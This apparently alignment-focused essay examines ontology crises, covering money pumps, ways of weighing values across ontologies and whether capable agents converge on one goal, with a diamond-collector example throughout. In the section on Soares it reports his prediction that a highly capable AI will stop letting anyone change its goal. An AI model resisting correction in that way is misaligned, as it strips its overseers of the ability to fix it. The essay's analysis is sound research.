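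Such a distribution isn't sufficient either. If it represents uncertainty, the agent still has to translate her goals into whichever ontology turns out to be right. If it represents a repertoire, it works only while each decision falls within one context. A doctor may think of a patient as a body during an operation and as a person when she talks to the family, without difficulty. But if the patient's brain has stopped working and she has to decide whether to switch off his ventilator, having both ways of thinking about him doesn't determine which one should guide the decision.

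A repertoire of ontologies can still make crises rarer. It lets people use a new theory for years before they have to decide what it means for their goals, and often they never have to. How much rarer it makes crises is unknown, because few studies have measured people's values in more than one context. Researchers could interview former believers at work, at home and at a religious funeral, asking the same questions about charity, punishment and death each time. If the answers changed with the setting and then changed back, that would suggest that keeping ontologies to separate contexts prevents some crises.

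## Whether a consistent or more capable agent would settle on one ontology

Someone who thinks agents need a single ontology can accept that people have a repertoire of ontologies and argue that it only postpones the crisis. A repertoire works while each decision falls within one context, but a plan that covers several years passes through many. A more capable agent can plan further ahead, so it more often has to compare outcomes that it values in different ontologies. To compare them, it needs a single ranking, which it could get by translating all its goals into one ontology or by deciding how much weight to give the goals in each. Either way, it has to make the kind of value judgement that a repertoire was supposed to avoid.

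### Paying to go back and forth

An agent that never makes this judgement can lose money. Suppose a diamond collector owns an antique stone that once belonged to a queen. At auctions he thinks of diamonds as gems with histories, and prefers the antique to a laboratory-grown stone with a nearly perfect lattice. At chemistry lectures he thinks of diamonds as arrangements of atoms, and prefers the laboratory stone. A dealer who attends both owns the laboratory stone and charges $10 for each swap. Each week the collector swaps the antique for the laboratory stone after Tuesday's lecture and swaps back at Saturday's auction. After fifty weeks he has spent $1,000 and owns the stone he started with.

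Philosophers call an agent in this position a money pump. In the usual version, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, all at the same time. Johan Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that such an agent would trade A for C and C for B, then pay a small fee to get from B back to A. This can happen even when the seller means well. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, imagines a kindly ice-cream seller who only wants his customers to have the ice cream they prefer, and charges a token fee. A customer with cyclic preferences like these still ends up poorer and no better off in any other way.

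The collector's preferences are less obviously at fault, because they never conflict at any one time. He may want the laboratory stone on Tuesdays and the antique on Saturdays, in which case $20 a week is the price of having each when he wants it. *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that money-pump arguments rely on assumptions about such details, for example that past trades don't affect what the agent now prefers. The collector wastes his money only if, on each occasion, he cares which stone he will own in the long run. Many goals do concern the long run, such as wanting a forest to survive.

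One reply is that contexts rarely alternate so neatly. The collector loses money only because he can reverse each trade and the dealer is there both times. Most important decisions are harder to reverse. But then inconsistency causes a different problem, because the outcome depends on when the agent happens to decide. If the collector could swap only once, the stone he ended up with would depend on whether the dealer approached him on a Tuesday or a Saturday.

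Another reply is that the agent can look ahead. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agent in the standard argument treats each choice as its last. If the collector thought through the whole week on Tuesday, he would see that swapping would leave him with the same antique and $20 less, and he would refuse to swap.

However, foresight does not always protect an agent from a money pump. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, describes one that works on agents who reason backwards from their last choice. Suppose a woman with cyclic preferences owns A. She can pay a small fee to keep it and end the dealing. If she refuses, she can swap A for B and stop there. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C. She knows she would accept C at the end, because she prefers it to A. So she would accept B before that, because she prefers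 B to C. She therefore pays the fee at the start, because she prefers A to B by more than the fee. Yet she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

The collector can get into similar trouble with only two stones. Suppose he has the laboratory stone on Tuesday and knows that he will pay $10 to exchange it for the antique on Saturday. A bank offers to lock the laboratory stone in a vault for $5 until the dealer leaves town. On Tuesday he would rather have the laboratory stone and lose $5 than have the antique and lose $10, so he should pay the bank to prevent him from making the exchange.

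He could avoid all these costs by following one policy in both contexts, such as keeping whichever stone he already has. He would not need a translation map and could go on thinking about gems at auctions and atoms at lectures. So an agent can avoid being a money pump without settling on one ontology, provided it still follows a policy chosen in one context when it moves to another. But a policy of keeping the stone he already has doesn't help a collector who owns neither stone and can afford only one.

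### Combining values from two ontologies

Suppose the collector gives a weight of 0.7 to the gem ontology and 0.3 to the atomic one. In the gem ontology, the antique (A) is worth 1 and the laboratory stone (B) is worth 0. In the atomic ontology, A is worth 0 and B is worth some positive number k. If he averages the two ontologies, the values are

V(A) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

V(B) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × k = 0.3k

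He should buy B if k is greater than 7/3, or about 2.33. For example, A is better when k is 2 (0.7 to 0.6), and B is better when k is 3 (0.9 to 0.7).

His preferences don't determine k, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If he doubled every utility in the atomic ontology, he would make the same choices whenever he thought in terms of atoms, so nobody could work out k by watching him at lectures. The weights don't determine k either, because he might seldom think in terms of atoms but care about them a great deal when he does.

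De Blanc's agent does not have this problem, because its values in every ontology come from one utility function and so are in the same units. An agent with a repertoire of ontologies has separate goals in each and no common scale for comparing them.

The same issue came up in the discussion of *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's essay on how values become coherent. A commenter suggested that someone whose moral rules conflict could be modelled as having a utility function for each rule and maximising the sum. Ngo replied that this only moves the problem to choosing how to scale the functions. The result is especially sensitive to that choice when two rules clash, which is when the person most needs an answer.

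Philosophers have studied a close parallel, moral uncertainty, in which someone is unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose she gives 0.7 probability to a theory that forbids breaking promises and 0.3 to one in which only suffering matters. To average their values, she has to know how a broken promise under the first theory compares with a headache under the second. Several philosophers have proposed statistical rules for putting theories on a common scale. One rule makes the difference between the best and worst options equal to 1 in every theory. This sets the collector's k to 1, so he buys A. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord favour a different rule, which makes the variance of the values, a measure of their spread, the same in every theory.

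These rules can disagree. Suppose there are 50 stones for sale. In the gem ontology, 25 antiques are worth 1 each and the rest are worth nothing, so the standard deviation is 0.5. In the atomic ontology, only B has any value, k, so the standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98) × k = 0.14k. Dividing each value by its standard deviation makes A worth 2 in the gem ontology and B worth about 7.1 in the atomic one. The weighted averages are 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for A and 0.3 × 7.1 = 2.1 for B, so he buys B. B scores higher because it is the only stone with value in the atomic ontology, which makes the standard deviation there small relative to B's value.

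If the seller withdraws 40 stones and leaves B, five antiques and four others, the average for B falls to 1.0 and the collector should buy A, even though neither A nor B has changed. The rule based on the best and worst options has a similar weakness. If the sale included an antique worth 10 in the gem ontology and nothing in the atomic one, A would be worth only a tenth of the new gem range, and B would win by 0.3 to 0.07.

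A defender of either rule could apply it to every possible option instead of the ones for sale. This is harder for ontologies than for moral theories. An agent can usually apply two moral theories to the same list of actions, but it has to use some ontology to write the list of options. A jeweller at the sale would list 50 stones, while a physicist could list an astronomical number of atomic arrangements for each stone. The variance depends on which list the agent uses.

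The collector could also choose without a common scale. He could sample an ontology and buy the stone it ranks highest. Or he could count each ontology's weight as votes for the stone it ranks highest, then buy the stone with the most votes.

| Method | Result for A and B |
|---|---|
| Averaging, with k = 2 | A, by 0.7 to 0.6 |
| Averaging, with k = 3 | B, by 0.9 to 0.7 |
| Averaging with equal ranges | A, by 0.7 to 0.3 |
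| Averaging with equal variances, 50 stones | B, by 2.1 to 1.4 |
| Averaging with equal variances, 10 stones | A, by 1.4 to 1.0 |
| Sampling | A with probability 0.7 |
| Voting | A, by 70 votes to 30 |

Neither sampling nor voting takes account of how much is at stake. The collector would be just as likely to buy A if B's flawless lattice mattered a thousand times more to him. Sampling can also make him a money pump again. If he draws a new ontology each time he meets the dealer, two successive draws differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the swaps cost him an average of $4.20 per meeting. He could avoid this by drawing once and keeping to the result.

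Another problem with voting is that an ontology with more than half the weight decides everything. With three ontologies of equal weight, there may be no stable winner. Suppose they rank three options, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. An agent that decided between each pair by vote would have the same cyclic preferences as in Gustafsson's example, even though each ontology ranks the options consistently.

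Bargaining can take account of the stakes without fixing k. The collector might buy antiques at nine sales and a laboratory stone at the tenth, if the tenth has the stone that matters most in terms of atoms. He only has to compare the sales within each ontology. *The self-unalignment problem* considers a similar possibility for any system made of conflicting parts. What the system "wants" might be whatever its present procedure produces, what the separate parts want, or the result of a Pareto-optimal procedure, meaning a result that can't be made better for one part without making it worse for another. But there are usually many such results. Buying antiques at eight sales and laboratory stones at two might also be Pareto-optimal, and the collector would still have to choose between the two bargains.

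### Whether capable minds sort themselves out

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, thinks a sufficiently capable mind will resolve such conflicts one way or another. In MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), he predicts that the first artificial minds will be a mess of connected makeshift parts, with no separate component that holds the goal. He thinks such a mind's eventual behaviour will depend on the details of how it reflects and resolves its internal tensions. He expects it to act as though it had one particular goal by the time it is far more intelligent than people. He also guesses that its goal will by then be cleanly separated from the rest of its thinking, but that the mind will no longer let anyone change it.

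Soares wrote the post to clear up a misunderstanding of his views, and he says it is not an argument for them. An example from a discussion of the post suggests how the argument might go. An AI system that values water learns that hydrogen comes in different forms. Ordinary water contains mostly protium, while heavy water contains deuterium, which has an extra neutron. Its goal is now ambiguous, as the diamond collector's was when he learned about carbon-14. The system might make heavy water on Mondays and Tuesdays and ordinary water for the rest of the week, repeatedly undoing its own work. The part of it that favors heavy water and the part that favors ordinary water could then each get more of what they aim for by disabling the other, or by agreeing to a fixed split, such as 90% of resources for heavy water and 10% for ordinary water. The system might also reflect on its values and conclude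 that only heavy water counts.

This is a good reason to expect a capable system to stop undoing its own work, but it does not show that the system will settle on one meaning of "water". PabloAMC, a commenter on *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all* (2023), a copy of Soares's post on another forum, objects that people seem to keep some uncertainty about their goals and that becoming more general does not necessarily remove it. A system unsure what "water" should mean could avoid irreversible steps while it looked for more information. It would waste very little by waiting, so it would not have to decide.

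Ngo describes a more specific way for values to become consistent, which he calls value systematisation. An agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest example is someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. They may once have valued honesty for its own sake, but now value it only when it helps people. Ngo thinks agents balance simplicity against keeping the values they already have, which he calls conservatism.

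A commenter doubts that an agent would have reason to do this. If it values X, Y and Z, and W is a simple rule that roughly summarises them, it can use W as a shortcut without starting to care about W itself. Ngo replies that X, Y and Z often give no answer in new situations. Suppose the owner of a gear wants that particular gear to keep turning, but the gear repairs itself by gradually replacing its atoms, so it becomes unclear how long it remains the same gear. "The gear that drives the piston" may be much easier to define, so the owner may come to value that instead. The commenter would say that the owner has discovered what he valued all along. On either description, the owner had to interpret his goal when his picture of the gear became more detailed, and a simple interpretation was attractive.

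The evidence from humans is mixed on whether more capable minds are more systematic. Ngo notes that people systematise their moral views much more than their taste in food, and that people of similar intelligence differ greatly in how much they systematise. Intelligence within the human range therefore does not seem to be enough to make someone systematic. Another participant in the discussion compares moral judgement to chess, in which a player's rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions as she improves. A third points out that all those exceptions serve the single aim of winning. The diamond collector has no comparable aim by which to decide whether history or atomic structure matters more.

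A perfectly consistent agent could still use more than one ontology. Ngo expects superintelligent systems to have world models with concepts at many scales, as people do. Such a system could think about particles in one calculation and people in the next and remain consistent, provided it ranked all outcomes in a single way. Soares's prediction, if correct, would therefore count against an agent keeping several conflicting goals, but not against it keeping several ontologies.

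Settling on one ontology would also leave open which goals survived. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the online companion to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes people who examine their values, resolve tensions among them and sometimes try to change how they feel. It argues that AI systems are unlikely to change themselves in the ways we would want. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the same companion, gives the example of someone torn between spite and harmony. A wiser person might tend to choose harmony, but an AI system would not necessarily have that conflict, so growing wiser would not lead it to the same choice.

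Making a mind more consistent could also destroy some of what it values. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value is spread through the mind, rather than being a single concept, plan or piece of brain tissue. For example, someone who meets an old friend may feel a warmth that soon fades, because the habits that once made up the friendship have gone. The essay answers "maybe" to the question of whether a more coherent mind would keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking. If human values are this spread out, a mind that kept a clear concept of friendship and discarded the old habits might become more consistent but lose most of the friendship.

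### Whether human solutions would work for more capable agents

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, argued that researchers studying how values can survive a change of ontology should pay much more attention to people. People learn to value things in the real world, such as pets and diamonds, and generally go on valuing them as they learn more about what those things are. Some mechanism in the brain must make this possible, and researchers who understood it might be able to build AI systems that did the same.

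The AI researcher Leo Gao agreed that the brain was worth studying but doubted that its solution to ontology identification would be good enough. He argued that the problem could be trivial in the best case and very hard in the worst, and that people may be an easy case. He thinks people use makeshift solutions that work often enough, whereas a powerful AI system needs one that works reliably. A person whose idea of a diamond is slightly wrong might buy the wrong ring, but a system that filled the universe with its idea of diamonds would make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

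Gao and Turner also disagreed about AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every possible program. Gao compared it to the infinitely large machines that computer scientists use to study which problems are hard, which help us understand real computers even though no real computer is infinite. Turner asked what evidence there was that AIXI is a good idealisation for this purpose, or that the problem has a neat solution in that framework. If people do not fit the framework, it leaves out the only working example. Gao thinks people do fit, as a lucky version of AIXI in which simply searching its programs for the concept of a diamond happens to work. Turner doubts this, because people's genes almost certainly do not build a circuit that searches the brain for thoughts about diamonds and rewards them.

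Turner has the stronger argument on this last point, since people learn about diamonds too late for their genes to have encoded values about diamonds. But this shows only that people acquire such values in some other way, which might still fail in an agent that could rethink its ontology more thoroughly than people can.

Another critic suggested that human values look stable mainly because people are limited. Wanting children and enjoying sex used to go together, until contraception let people have one without the other. Turner replied by asking whether someone choosing among pills whose effects on his values he understood would pick one that left him with almost completely different values. Presumably he would not. This is a good argument that people would protect their values from a change they could foresee. It works less well for contraception, because the people who used it did not set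 out to change their values and found only afterwards that two things they had valued together could be separated.

Supporters of Turner's approach compare it with flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for much larger aircraft. Whether a mechanism scales depends on how it works, so the limits of the original example are weak evidence either way. But the comparison helps Turner only once researchers understand the mechanism well enough to calculate what it would do in new cases, as engineers can for a wing that nobody has built. Nobody can yet calculate whether a person's attachment to her friends would survive a radically different ontology.

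*How are you dealing with ontology identification* also asks for evidence from people who expect the problem to solve itself. Some hope that a program trained to report what an AI system knows will translate the system's knowledge correctly by default. The post compares this with the worry that neural networks would be unable to generalise from their training, which researchers largely dropped after seeing many networks generalise well. The post finds no comparable evidence for ontology identification.

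To support Turner's view, researchers would need to identify how people keep their values, reproduce the mechanism in an AI system, and show that it still works after the system changes its ontology. They could train a system to collect diamonds in a simulated world, let it discover that the diamonds are made of smaller parts, and see what it collects afterwards. Gao's argument would gain support if systems did well when the old concept had one obvious counterpart but failed when it had several, particularly if more capable systems failed more often. So far he has argued that hard cases are possible, but he has not shown that training produces them.

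To test Soares's prediction, researchers would have to compare the choices of successive AI systems across contexts. They could ask a system how much of one good it would give up for another, first in a conversation about gems and then in one about atoms. If he is right, the two answers should move closer together as systems become more capable, even when nobody trains them to be consistent. Experiments on AI systems so far have mostly measured networks' internal representations or statements rather than the trades they would make.
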